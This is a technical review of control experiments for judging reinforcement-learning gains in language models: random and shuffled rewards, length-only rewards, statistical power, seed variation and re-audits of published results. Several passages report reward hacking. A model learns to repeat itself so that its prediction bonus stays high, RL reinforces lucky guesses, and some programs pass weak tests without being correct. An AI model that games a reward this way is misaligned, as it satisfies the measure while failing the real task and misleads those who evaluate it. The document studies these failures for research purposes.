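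Before the runs finished, Wang registered predictions by publishing digital fingerprints of the predictions. The one for random vocabulary included how to interpret the result. A gain similar to the one from true targets would suggest that the update and its format caused the improvement, while a score near the baseline would suggest that information about the environment did. This left less room to reinterpret a surprising result afterwards.

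The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that content contributes nothing. Wang repeated the true and shuffled conditions with two more seeds. Late in training, true targets averaged 60.9% and shuffled targets 61.8%, compared with 46.7% for the baseline. Pairing the runs by seed gives a 95% interval of about −14 to +12 points for the effect of correct content. The results provide no evidence that correct content helps, but they can't rule out a contribution almost as large as the 14-point gain.

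Results differed on the larger Qwen3-8B, where two of three runs with true targets collapsed to zero success and the third reached 85.0%. The only run with shuffled targets reached 79.3%. Wang suggests that true targets are riskier at this size, but even if shuffled targets collapsed just as often, a single run would avoid collapse a third of the time.

### When the reward itself causes the damage

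Wang also used the predictions as a reward, with an extra bonus of at most 0.1 over a whole task. On Qwen3-4B this lowered success to about 1%. Such a small bonus matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all four attempts at a task fail and their bonuses are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Bonuses a tenth as large would give the same advantages. The model learned to repeat itself in situations where its predictions were always right.

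Wang replaced the bonus with random values of the same variance to separate this behaviour from the effect of noise. The success rate fell to 23.4%, well below the baseline, but the model did not collapse. Noise of that size was therefore harmful by itself, but total collapse required a bonus that the model could learn to exploit.

Removing the division prevented the collapse, and the model trained with the prediction reward then scored 52.9% in the final test, ten points above the baseline. The matching control, which had the same change to the algorithm but no prediction reward, scored 57.9%. The baseline differed in both the algorithm and the reward, so comparing against it could not show whether the prediction reward helped.

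### Format rewards and lucky guesses

A format-only reward also gives the model a consistent target. It tests whether a gain required rewarding correct answers or only answers in the format the checker requires. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, format alone produced nearly half the gain from true rewards. But this control doesn't match the amount of training well. Once every answer has the right format, all the rewards are equal and the updates stop, while a true-reward run continues. An auditor could keep the updates going by giving badly formatted answers zero and rewarding each of the others with probability one half.

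Even a reward for matching the known answer can reinforce guessing as well as reasoning. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can guess the right option in a four-choice question 25% of the time. If it reasons its way to the answer in 20% of attempts and guesses in the rest, it is right 40% of the time, and half of its rewards go to guesses. GRPO makes this worse because it gives extra weight to rare successes, including lucky guesses.

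The paper argues that the problem extends to ordinary mathematics, because 56% of the problems in the MATH training set have short answers from a limited range. However, weighting its estimated guess rates by the number of problems of each type gives an average success rate of only about 1.5%. A model that knows which answers are common could score 2.69% by answering "2" every time. The paper also reports 20.6% for choosing at random among the ten most common answers. That can't be an accuracy, because no mixture of fixed answers can beat the best one, so it is presumably the share of problems whose answer is on the list.

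As a remedy, the researchers give every right answer the same weight, however many others in the group are right. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, this raised the average on four benchmarks with limited answer sets by 4.5 points over GRPO, and the average on four open-answer benchmarks by only 0.2. The pattern fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because DAPO, which still gives rare successes more weight, beat GRPO by 4.3 points on the same limited-answer benchmarks. A more direct control would be to ask the multiple-choice questions again without the options, which would keep the mathematics the same but make guessing much harder.

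### Two test suites for the same programs

Another way to test the value of correct rewards is to make them more accurate and keep everything else the same. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did this in a preregistered experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and 250 programming tasks. One set of runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs pass. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both sets used the same five seeds and 400 training steps.

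About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the larger suite. The researchers examined these programs and judged 48% of them (interval 36% to 61%) to be truly wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the new tests, so the stricter reward had errors too.

On tasks outside the training set, the stricter tests gave an advantage of 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. This met the preregistered criterion of a bound below 1.5 points, but that criterion was generous, because training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. The result is still consistent with a 0.75-point advantage, which would be roughly a quarter to a half of that improvement. The reward rates also differed, because more programs pass weaker tests. Without a shuffled or random-reward run, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement depended on either set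 of tests.

Before training, the researchers drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Among programs that passed only the original tests, untrained models produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as trained models did for 9 of the 11 most persistent errors. Training therefore seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught new ways to exploit the tests, at least in short runs with small models.

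### Length in training on human preferences

Alignment researchers often train models to give answers that people prefer, on tasks where no program can check correctness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would choose, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People often prefer longer answers, and reward models often score them higher, so the matching control rewards length alone.

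Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran this control on 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Their reward was highest at a target length and fell in proportion to distance from it, so an answer half as long as the target earned 0.5. The table shows how often simulated human judges preferred each model's answers to those of the supervised starting model. The last column shows the result without any training, using the longest of eight answers from the starting model for each prompt.

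| Task | Learned reward (%) | Length-only reward (%) | Longest of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 58 | 56 | 48 |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Conversation (RLCD) | 63 | 64 | 52 |

With 500 test prompts per task, the one- and two-point differences between the first two columns are well within sampling error. The learned reward therefore had no clear advantage over a rule that ignored the content of the answers.

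Greater length doesn't fully explain the gains, however. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and the judges did not prefer them, while the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that length-only training also encouraged more descriptive answers, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT and RLCD win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

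Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in the reward model's score remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The learned reward therefore depended on length more in some tasks than in others.

Later work suggests that a length control should match how the audited reward model's scores vary with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) estimated this relationship for one reward model. Scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases declined slightly. A control that always gives longer answers a higher reward would exaggerate this length bias. An auditor could instead fit the curve and use it as the length-only reward.

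### Choosing a control

| Control | Feature held fixed | Rival explanation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rewards | Number of rewards for each question | The reward rate, and which questions produce updates |
| Yoked rewards | The full sequence of rewards during training | A reward rate that rises over time |
| Random rewards on identical answers | The answers and the number of rewards | Practice on different answers |
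| Compute-matched replay | Number of passes over the data | Extra computation |
| Shuffled targets | The wording, format and amount of extra text | Practice at producing that kind of text |
| Random-vocabulary targets | The format and the extra training step | Any benefit of learning a fixed format |
| Noise of matched variance | The size of the variation in reward | Disturbance from a noisy reward |
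| Format-only reward | The required answer format | Answers that are easier for the checker to find |
| Questions without answer options | The problem itself | Lucky guesses |
| Length-only reward | The incentive to reach a given length | A preference for longer answers |

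## Decision rules: from control results to a verdict

After the control runs, an auditor needs a rule for drawing a conclusion from the scores. Gao proposes numerical thresholds, while Xu and colleagues and Tu and colleagues list what a paper should report. The thresholds are easy to apply but fail several simple tests. The reporting lists are sounder, but neither calls for a run with random rewards, so a paper could satisfy both and still credit its reward with a gain that the same training would have produced with random rewards.

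### Thresholds for prior strength

Gao's procedure starts by estimating prior strength, the chance that the starting model's most common answer is correct. The advice depends on the estimate:

- At 0.65 or above, most of the difference between true and random rewards is probably elicitation, so work on the reward is a low priority.
- At 0.35 or below, majority-vote rewards may do harm, so work on the reward is a high priority. The team should run all four conditions before it trains at a larger scale.
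- In between, the team should run all four conditions and expect only a range for the parts near 0.5.

Estimating prior strength by pass@1, as Gao suggests, can lead to the wrong advice. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a pass@1 of 46.7% and a majority-vote accuracy of 66.4% on MATH-500. A team going by pass@1 should run all four conditions, even though majority-vote accuracy, which is what the definition describes, is high enough for the team to treat the reward as a low priority.

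The boundaries of 0.35 and 0.65 have little justification beyond being two of the five prior strengths Gao simulated. At 0.65, the answer key still added 4.8 points beyond majority voting in the simulator, a gain few teams would dismiss.

Gao also allows the auditor to report the parts as single figures only if the 95% interval for elicitation in a pilot excludes zero. Otherwise, the auditor may report only a bound. This rule confuses small effects with imprecise measurements. At a prior strength of 0.25, the simulator put elicitation at 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.3. This precise result shows that elicitation is close to zero, so nearly all of the difference between true and random rewards comes from the answer key, yet the rule does not allow a point estimate. An estimate of 20 points with an interval from 5 to 35 would pass, although it is much less precise. A better rule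 would use the width of the interval for the part that the paper makes a claim about, which is usually reward design.

Gao calls the pilot a hard requirement but reports no intervals for the small GRPO runs on real models. Elicitation in those runs was only one or two problems in 50, so neither estimate would have passed the pilot. The paper still reports a reward-design share for both models.

Another threshold determines whether a result from one model can be applied to another. If the interaction between reward and prior strength reaches 0.03, the auditor should give bounds instead of a single figure. The simulator's interaction is 0.089, which exceeds the threshold, although the paper mistakenly compares a ratio with it. The threshold is also too loose to rule out large errors. If the factors are coded −1 and +1, as the simulator's other results imply, an interaction of 0.03 means that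 the answer key's advantage over majority voting differs by 4 × 0.03, or 12 points, between the weak and the strong model, so a team could pass the test and still be off by almost that much.

### The 0.90 rule

Gao calls a result dominated by elicitation or by reward design if that part's share exceeds 0.90. The paper prints this formula:

share of a part = |part| / (|elicitation| + |reward design|)

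It then applies the rule to two simulated model families, which stand in for published results on Qwen-Math and on OLMo and Llama.

| Simulated family | Elicitation share in the paper | Reward-design share in the paper | Verdict in the paper | Larger share by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-like (prior strength 0.80) | 0.981 | 0.019 | Elicitation dominates | 0.98 |
| OLMo/Llama-like (prior strength 0.35) | −0.179 | 1.179 | Reward design dominates | 0.87 |

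Shares calculated from absolute values can't be negative or greater than 1, so the paper's figures must come from a different formula. They fit if each part is divided by the signed difference between true and random rewards. The printed formula gives the OLMo/Llama-like family a reward-design share of 1.179 / (1.179 + 0.179), or 0.87. This is below 0.90, so the rule gives no verdict. The verdict on the Qwen-Math-like family is the same under both formulas.

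Neither formula is a good decision rule. If negative values keep their signs, the reward-design share exceeds 1 whenever elicitation is negative and true rewards beat random ones, even if the answer key adds very little. In Gao's GRPO runs with Llama, the share is 1.5, so the verdict is that reward design dominates. If the majority-vote run had solved two more of the 50 problems, the share would have been 0.5 and the verdict would have changed.

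With absolute values, the harm done by majority voting reduces the credit given to the answer key. At a prior strength of 0.20, where the votes are worst, the reward-design share is 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.076), or 0.78. That share is lower than at 0.35, although a team with such a model has even less reason to rely on votes.

Both formulas also leave out the null, which makes up almost three quarters of the total gain in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. Elicitation's share of the remaining gain is 0.74, so under the rule neither part dominates. An auditor would do better to drop the label and report all three parts in points, each with an interval.

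### What two reporting standards require

Xu and colleagues recommend seven practices, each of which would have prevented a wrong conclusion in their own study:

- Run a frozen control for every statistic, and report its result with an interval.
- Give the control the same design as the trained run, including the number of checkpoints.
- Decide whether a model can solve a problem from its solve rate over many samples, not from one answer.
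- Test each problem against a pooled baseline instead of counting expansions above a threshold.
- Record answer length at every checkpoint.
- Calculate the number of problems needed before comparing gains and losses.
- Train with at least three seeds, and score them all on the same problems.

They say five of these need no new experiments. The additional controls in their study cost about $400, including $282 for more training seeds and $88 for enough problems to compare the methods.

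The minimum standard from Tu and colleagues begins with matched sampling budgets. A paper should plot accuracy against the number of samples for both the starting model and the trained one, and report results from at least three seeds with their spread. Beside each accuracy figure, it should give the number of unanswered questions, the accuracy on questions both models attempted, and a measure of calibration. If a language model grades the answers, researchers should have it grade the same answers under several prompts and report how much the scores change. They should also screen each benchmark for leaked questions, use leaked benchmarks only as tests of memory, and include at least one clean test set. The paper says earlier that the standard also covers instruction following, but the standard as written omits it.

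Both lists include using many samples per problem, measuring both models in the same way and reporting uncertainty. Both also set a minimum of three seeds, but they may mean different things by it. Xu and colleagues mean three training runs. Tu and colleagues place the requirement under evaluation budgets and cite Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose seeds varied the evaluation of finished models. A team that trained once and evaluated three times could therefore claim to meet the requirement as worded. Otherwise the lists complement each other, since one covers measured nulls and statistical power and the other covers leaked and unanswered questions.

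The requirement for a clean test set needs its own null, which is how often a model completes questions it can't have seen. Tu and colleagues want a set on which the model shows no sign of completing questions, even from long openings. Read literally, this rule would exclude AIME 2025 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the model could complete a few of the exam's questions from long openings, even though the exam is newer than the model and can't have leaked. Tu and colleagues use a less strict measure, whether the model reaches the right answer from 80% of the question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58.0% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. The newer Qwen3-14B-Base did so for 58.2% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. They also checked that Qwen models aren't simply better at finishing questions. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5%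 exactly and a Llama model completed 19.9%.

### How many questions an audit needs

In Gao's GRPO runs, Qwen solved 44% of the problems after random rewards and 48% after majority-vote rewards. The usual conventions for testing such a difference allow a 5% chance of a false positive and require an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions:

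n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single problem. If each model answers each problem once and the comparison is unpaired, V is 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.44 × 0.56, or 0.496. Detecting the difference then requires about 2,400 problems per condition. Gao used 50, and even the whole GSM8K test set is too small.

An unpaired comparison uses only the two overall scores. A paired one takes the difference on each question, which removes the variation that arises because some questions are hard for both models. Repeated sampling removes the luck in individual answers. In Miller's formula for a paired comparison, these are separate terms:

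V = ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K

ω² is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the two models' success rates. Each model contributes one σ²/K, where σ² is the average variance of a single answer and K is the number of answers per question. The table gives the number of questions needed to detect a 4-point difference. It assumes, as Miller does in an example, that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

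| Comparison | 1 answer per question | 10 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2,450 | 980 | 840 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 2,040 | 570 | 430 |
| Paired, correlation 0.9 | 1,720 | 250 | 110 |

The correlation measures how far the two models agree about which questions are hard. A high value is plausible for a model and its own trained version. Pairing saves little when each model answers once, because luck in the answers dominates. With 64 answers and a correlation of 0.9, it cuts the requirement from 840 questions to 110. (The printed example in Miller says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third. By the paper's own formula the reduction is a half, so the 969 questions it gives for a 3-point difference should be about 730.)

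Under the same assumptions and a correlation of 0.9, the smallest difference MATH-500 can reliably detect is 7.4 points with one answer per question and 1.9 points with 64. For a single year of AIME, which has only 30 questions, it is 7.6 points even with 64 answers per question. The questions in real benchmarks aren't evenly spread in difficulty, so an auditor should replace these assumptions with figures from a pilot. The software library *evalci* (2026) does the calculation and can account for questions that are hard for both models.

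Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent samples. The refusal probe by Xu and colleagues had 50 requests with four responses to each. Treating the 200 responses as independent gave a standard error of 3.2 to 3.5 points, but grouping them by request gave 4.4 to 5.7.

An audit usually needs more questions than the paper it examines, because each part of a gain tends to be smaller than the whole. The number needed scales with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. If the answer key accounts for 2 points of an 8-point gain, detecting that part takes 16 times as many questions as detecting the full gain.

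### Why training seeds are a separate problem

Testing a trained model on more questions measures that model better, but it doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out. Researchers encountered this problem in reinforcement learning before they considered it in language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained standard algorithms on simulated control tasks and changed only the random seed. The results varied so much that comparisons between algorithms became unreliable.

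*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats a change of seed as a control condition, since it shows how much results vary under the same training recipe. This variation was roughly twice the error bar that papers usually report.

If final scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, and the auditor has unlimited questions, each condition needs about

seeds = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / δ)²

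With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting the 4-point difference takes 25 seeds per condition. The random, majority-vote and true conditions would then require 75 training runs in total. By the same formula, a 5-point difference needs 16 seeds per condition, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference 98.

In some setups, results vary much less between seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on the average of six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 answers per question. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Across three seeds, the new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with a small model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with a larger one, so three seeds were enough to distinguish the gains from seed variation.

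Repeating an experiment with other seeds can support one gain seen in the main run and undermine another. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a modified GRPO beat the original on AIME by 1.0 point in pass@1 in the main run, but trailed it by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two other seeds. Its advantage in pass@256 was 4.4 points in the main run and 3.4 and 2.3 points with the other seeds.

Three seeds are therefore a minimum. They can expose an unstable result but often can't measure its size, because the 95% interval for an average of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, could not reliably rank its methods with three seeds, and warns that using only a few seeds can also understate the variation. Xu and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.0076 for a difference between two methods by pooling problems from two seeds,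 but did not rely on it because pooling treats those seeds as the only ones possible.

### Fixing the rules in advance

An auditor who chooses the rules after seeing the scores can steer the verdict, even unintentionally. Preregistration, recording the plan publicly before the results exist, prevents this only if others can check the record. Gao describes the rules as preregistered and promises to publish whatever the outcome, but names no registry and gives no date for the plan. The paper also contains two incompatible share formulas. Readers can't tell which came first, and the OLMo/Llama verdict depends on which one did. Wang's digital fingerprints for the ALFWorld predictions are a simple alternative that anyone can verify.

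A useful plan fixes every choice that could change the result:

- the benchmark version, prompt, length limit and rule for extracting answers
- the number of training steps and seeds, and what happens to runs that collapse
- the comparisons to test, and the correction for testing several
- the exact formula for any share or verdict
- the smallest difference that would matter

An auditor can reach a negative verdict by using the smallest difference that matters as a threshold. Suppose it is 2 points. If the interval for the advantage of true over random rewards runs from 3 to 7 points, the correct signal made a difference that matters. If it runs from −1 to 1, any advantage is too small to matter. If it runs from −3 to 6, the result is inconclusive, although a careless auditor would report it as "no significant difference".

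### From pattern to claim

In the table below, "evidence" means that an experiment has produced the pattern and supports the reading. "Inference" means that the reading follows from the logic of the controls, but nobody has tested it as a rule on real models. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the readings are for runs with matched settings and enough questions and seeds to distinguish the pattern from noise.

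| Pattern across conditions | What the author may claim | What to run next | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frozen model's repeat scores differ as much as the trained model's score does from them | No gain yet | More answers per question and more frozen repeats | Evidence (Xu and colleagues) |
| The gain appears under only one answer extractor or length limit | Better formatting or shorter answers | A second extractor on the stored answers, and a longer limit | Evidence (Lyu; Yang) |
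| Random rewards produce much of the gain from true rewards | Training raised the score, but much of the rise can occur without a correct signal | Unseen problems, another model family and more seeds | Evidence (Shao and colleagues) |
| Random rewards do nothing, while majority-vote and true rewards help equally | Feedback helped, but the answer key has no demonstrated advantage over voting | Majority-vote accuracy before training, and a longer run to check for collapse | Simulation (Gao); inference for real models |
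| Majority-vote rewards lower the score and true rewards raise it | The answer key mattered, and voting is a poor substitute on this task | The same comparison on a stronger model | Simulation (Gao); inference for real models |
| True rewards beat every control on unseen problems | Information about correctness contributed to the gain for this model and task | Accuracy at many values of k, before any claim of new ability | Inference |
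| The gain appears on an old benchmark but not on a new one | A gain on the old benchmark only, with leaked questions as a possible cause | The starting model's pass@k on the new problems, to check that they are within reach | Inference |
| True and random rewards both leave the score flat | Nothing about the value of the reward | A positive control, such as a later checkpoint or easier problems | Evidence (Mao and colleagues) |
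| Seeds disagree about the direction of the effect | A range of outcomes, with no general direction | More seeds, with the number calculated from the observed spread | Evidence (Xu and colleagues) |
| The model answers more questions but is no more accurate on the shared ones | A greater willingness to answer, not greater honesty or reliability | Separate counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions, and a manual check of the unanswered ones | Evidence (Tu and colleagues) |

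## Re-auditing published results, and whether the re-audits are fair

A re-audit checks a published gain under controls that the original paper didn't include. The auditor rarely has everything the original researchers had, so they fill the gaps with substitutes, such as another group's score for the starting model, a similar training method, or a simulation. A poor substitute can make the original paper's result look false when it is sound, or sound when it is weak.

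### Seven papers with low starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's scores for untrained models with scores for the same models from their developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised evaluation. The papers' scores were often much lower. In quite a few cases, even the paper's score after training was below the other source's score for the untrained model, so better evaluation settings might have raised the score as much as training did.

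The critics did not run any of the models. Where a paper described its evaluation, they guessed what had lowered the starting score. The table takes these guesses from Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a blog summary of the critique, so some details may differ from the original.

| What the audited paper trained with | Suspected reason for the low starting score |
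|---|---|
| Random and other spurious rewards | Unspecified, but the score is far below other measurements |
| A reward for confident predictions | Answers in the wrong format on GSM8K |
| A single training example | An unsuitable temperature, and different procedures before and after training |
| A reward for the model's certainty (INTUITOR) | No worked examples in the prompt, and a poor output format |
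| The probability of the reference answer (VeriFree) | A temperature of zero, against the developer's advice for Qwen3 |
| Lower entropy in the model's outputs | A temperature that was too low |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | Probably a mismatch in temperature or prompt |

The critics' method depends on a reliable reference score, but published scores for the same model can differ widely. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the paper on training with a single example reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a gain of 37.6 points. If the trained score is right, the gain is only 21.9 points from the starting score of 51.7% reported by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and 6.9 points from the 66.7% reported by Tu and colleagues.

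A standardised evaluation can also badly mismeasure a particular model, as Hochlehnert and colleagues' probably did when it gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 3.3% on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues reported 3.0% for the same model, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed the error.

The Qwen developers also put a few worked examples in the prompt when they scored their models, while some of the audited papers may have tested their trained models without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not fully fair, but maintain that better reasoning should raise scores more than a few examples do. This is a good argument against a claim that training taught the model to reason, but it doesn't show how much the training added, because the examples might have helped the trained model too. The problem doesn't affect the case against *Spurious Rewards*, since Hochlehnert and colleagues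 used no worked examples.

One version of the critique, on a discussion forum, suggests that the improvements in most of the papers could be illusory. Chandak and colleagues make a weaker claim on their own page, that the size of the improvements is unclear. A comparison of published numbers supports the weaker claim.

### One missing measurement

A reader on the forum pointed out that the comparison doesn't show whether a better evaluation would add about 15 points to the starting model's score alone or to every model's score, trained or not. If it raised every score equally, the reported gain would be correct.

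The random-reward result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows how much this matters. The table gives its MATH-500 scores in percent.

| Model | Settings of Shao and colleagues | Settings of Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.4 | 64.3 |
| After training with random rewards | 70.8 | Unknown |

If the trained model scores 70.8% under both settings, random rewards added 6.5 points. If its score instead rises by 14.9 points from one setting to the other, as the starting model's did, it reaches 85.7% and the gain is still 21.4 points.

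The larger figure is hard to believe, because a model trained with random rewards would have to beat every trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation, including the developer's instruction-tuned version at 82.9%. If it did no better than the best reinforcement-learning version, at 79.4%, its gain would be at most about 15 points. The gain has no similar lower limit, because the model might do worse with a prompt it never saw in training.

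The smaller figure has some precedent, because two evaluations gave Oat-Zero nearly the same score even though their scores for its starting model differed by 15 points. But Oat-Zero wasn't trained on random rewards, so it is only a rough guide.

The critics agreed that someone should rescore all the models under one setup, but said that as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained weights. They added that two other groups had measured the starting model at 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500. They also narrowed their claim, saying that if different settings alone can raise the score, it is unclear whether the training improved reasoning. The reader then took the critique to mean that the papers had given too little evidence, not that they were probably wrong, and the critique can't establish much more than that.

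The reader also pointed out that the developer's own report gives the starting model only 55.4% with four worked examples, which makes 49.4% look less strange. The critics replied, less convincingly this time, that this figure covers the whole MATH test set and so isn't comparable with MATH-500. MATH-500 is a uniform random sample of that test set, so scores on the two should rarely differ by more than 4 or 5 points. Differences in the prompt more likely explain the gap between 55.4% and 64%.

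Other people repeated the corrected gain without the assumption behind it. Baobao Algorithm Notes put the net improvement at about 5 points "when evaluated with the proper baseline", although nobody had evaluated the trained model that way. A summary of the paper by Shao and colleagues on the research blog of Graphcore, a chip company, subtracts about 15 points from every gain and labels the results as estimates. The same calculation with the figures from June 2025 gives:

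| Reward | Reported gain (points) | Gain over 64.3% if the trained score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| True | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority-vote | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| One example | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Wrong-label | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The correction leaves the 7.7-point difference between true and random rewards unchanged, but random rewards now produce 46% of the true reward's gain instead of 74%. It therefore weakens the claim that random rewards nearly match true ones more than the claim that they help. This assumes that none of the trained models would benefit from better settings, which might be true for some rewards and not for others.

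Scoring both models under both settings would settle the question. The auditor should draw many answers per question, because one answer per question on MATH-500 is too few to reliably detect a gain as small as 6.5 points. The team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, links to released models and code, so an outsider could make these measurements if the release includes a model trained with random rewards.

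### How the audited team responded

Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts, one of which was Latin placeholder text.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score (%) | Readable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The words "Math Problem" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, another research project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 |
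| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

These results support the critics' main factual complaint. With Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt, the team's own software gave a starting score of 61.6%, close to the disputed 64.3%. With the placeholder text, the untrained model came within two points of the score after random-reward training. That comparison somewhat overstates how much placeholder text helps, since the researchers say that randomly chosen prompts don't always help and they highlighted one that did.

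The results give less support to the idea that formatting explains the low score. The "Math Problem" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default but scored 6.4 points higher. Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt produced the most readable answers but only the third-best score.

The team also repeated the training under each prompt with true, format and random rewards, and concluded in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that the findings hold across prompts. The paper reports that the runs with the default, "Math Problem" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts reached similar final scores. If so, the size of the gain depends on the prompt, because the SimpleRL-Zoo run started 13.8 points above the default one and must have gained about 14 points less. These runs don't provide the missing measurement either, because each prompt had its own trained model. They also lasted only about 140 steps,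 less than half as long as the main runs, and random rewards work slowly.

Shao and colleagues kept the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points in their February 2026 revision and in the version for the 2026 ICML conference, but they changed their interpretation. In June 2025 they wrote that training must somehow bring out useful reasoning from pre-training. In the revised abstract, they warn that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards and "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The team and its critics now largely agree on that point.

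A fair account should also include the limits that Shao and colleagues reported from the start. Random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. But on AIME 2025, an exam newer than any of the models, rewards other than the true one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The critique quotes slightly different gains from those in the June 2025 paper, apparently from an earlier release. For the format reward, the critique gives a gain of 16.4 points and the paper gives 13.8. The random-reward figure is the same in both, so the dispute doesn't depend on this difference, but a re-audit should state which version it examines.

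### Rerunning a method with parts changed

Rerunning the training avoids the problems of comparing published numbers, but an auditor who changes the method may no longer be testing the original result.

Shao and colleagues, whose own work was audited, also reran two published methods on ten models to see whether the gains extended beyond the Qwen family. The methods were TTRL, the majority-vote method by Zuo and colleagues, and training on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models and often failed on others.

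The re-auditing team ran TTRL with its original code and settings, and the gains on Qwen models served as a positive control, so a failure on other models is unlikely to be a programming error. It could still reflect settings that suit Qwen, because the team lacked the computing budget to tune them for each model. The failures also weren't universal, since Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

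The rerun of the single-example method was less faithful. Shao and colleagues left out the entropy loss, which encourages varied answers and which the original researchers had found helpful. They also used the same training example for every model, although the original paper suggests that different models may need different examples. Their training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 54.8% on MATH-500. The original researchers' trained model scored 71.2% when Shao and colleagues tested it, so the rerun reproduced less than half of the gain. They disclose this in an appendix. Without the comparison, a reader might have blamed the method for a weakness of the rerun.

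Xu and colleagues moved further from the method they were examining. TTRL uses the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, but their main majority-vote runs train the model only to imitate solutions that agree with the vote. Suppose six of eight answers agree. Imitation trains on those six and discards the other two. Reinforcement learning, with the group mean subtracted, gives each of the six an advantage of +0.25 and each of the other two an advantage of −0.75, so it also suppresses the minority answers. If all eight agree, imitation still trains on the question, while reinforcement learning gets no signal from it.

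The two methods therefore learn from different questions. In the first round of the reinforcement-learning runs on AIME, only about 135 of roughly 250 questions produced any update. Imitation could use nearly all 250 or so, including the unanimous ones, most of which the model already answers reliably.

TTRL also normally trains on the unlabelled test questions, whereas Xu and colleagues used separate training problems for their main comparison. This is a sensible way to compare several methods on equal terms, but it tests whether learning carries over to new problems, and Zuo and colleagues mainly reported improvement on the questions used in training.

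Xu and colleagues state both differences and added reinforcement-learning runs to address the first. Those runs collapsed on AIME, but a run on the easier difficulty band gained 19 problems and lost nine, so the code could train a model successfully. The collapse is still weak evidence about TTRL, because the implementation also differed from the original by using a newer model, LoRA instead of full training, and no clipping. Before treating the collapse as evidence against TTRL, an auditor would have to reproduce the published gain on the original model, then change one component at a time until the gain disappeared.

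Whether a modified method is a fair test depends on what the original researchers claimed:

- If they claimed that agreement among a model's answers is a useful teaching signal in general, imitation runs are relevant evidence.
- If they claimed that reinforcement learning with this signal works, the test has to use reinforcement learning.
- If they claimed a particular score for a particular model, only a close replication can contradict it.

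Xu and colleagues respect these limits and claim only that their own short runs did not expand what the model could solve. Zuo and colleagues' higher scores are compatible with that, because a model's average score can rise without the model gaining new ability.

### Simulated stand-ins for published results

Gao describes the verdicts on the simulated Qwen-Math-like and OLMo/Llama-like families as re-audits of "two named published results". Gao names the families but no specific experiment, and cites only the paper by Shao and colleagues for the contrast between them.

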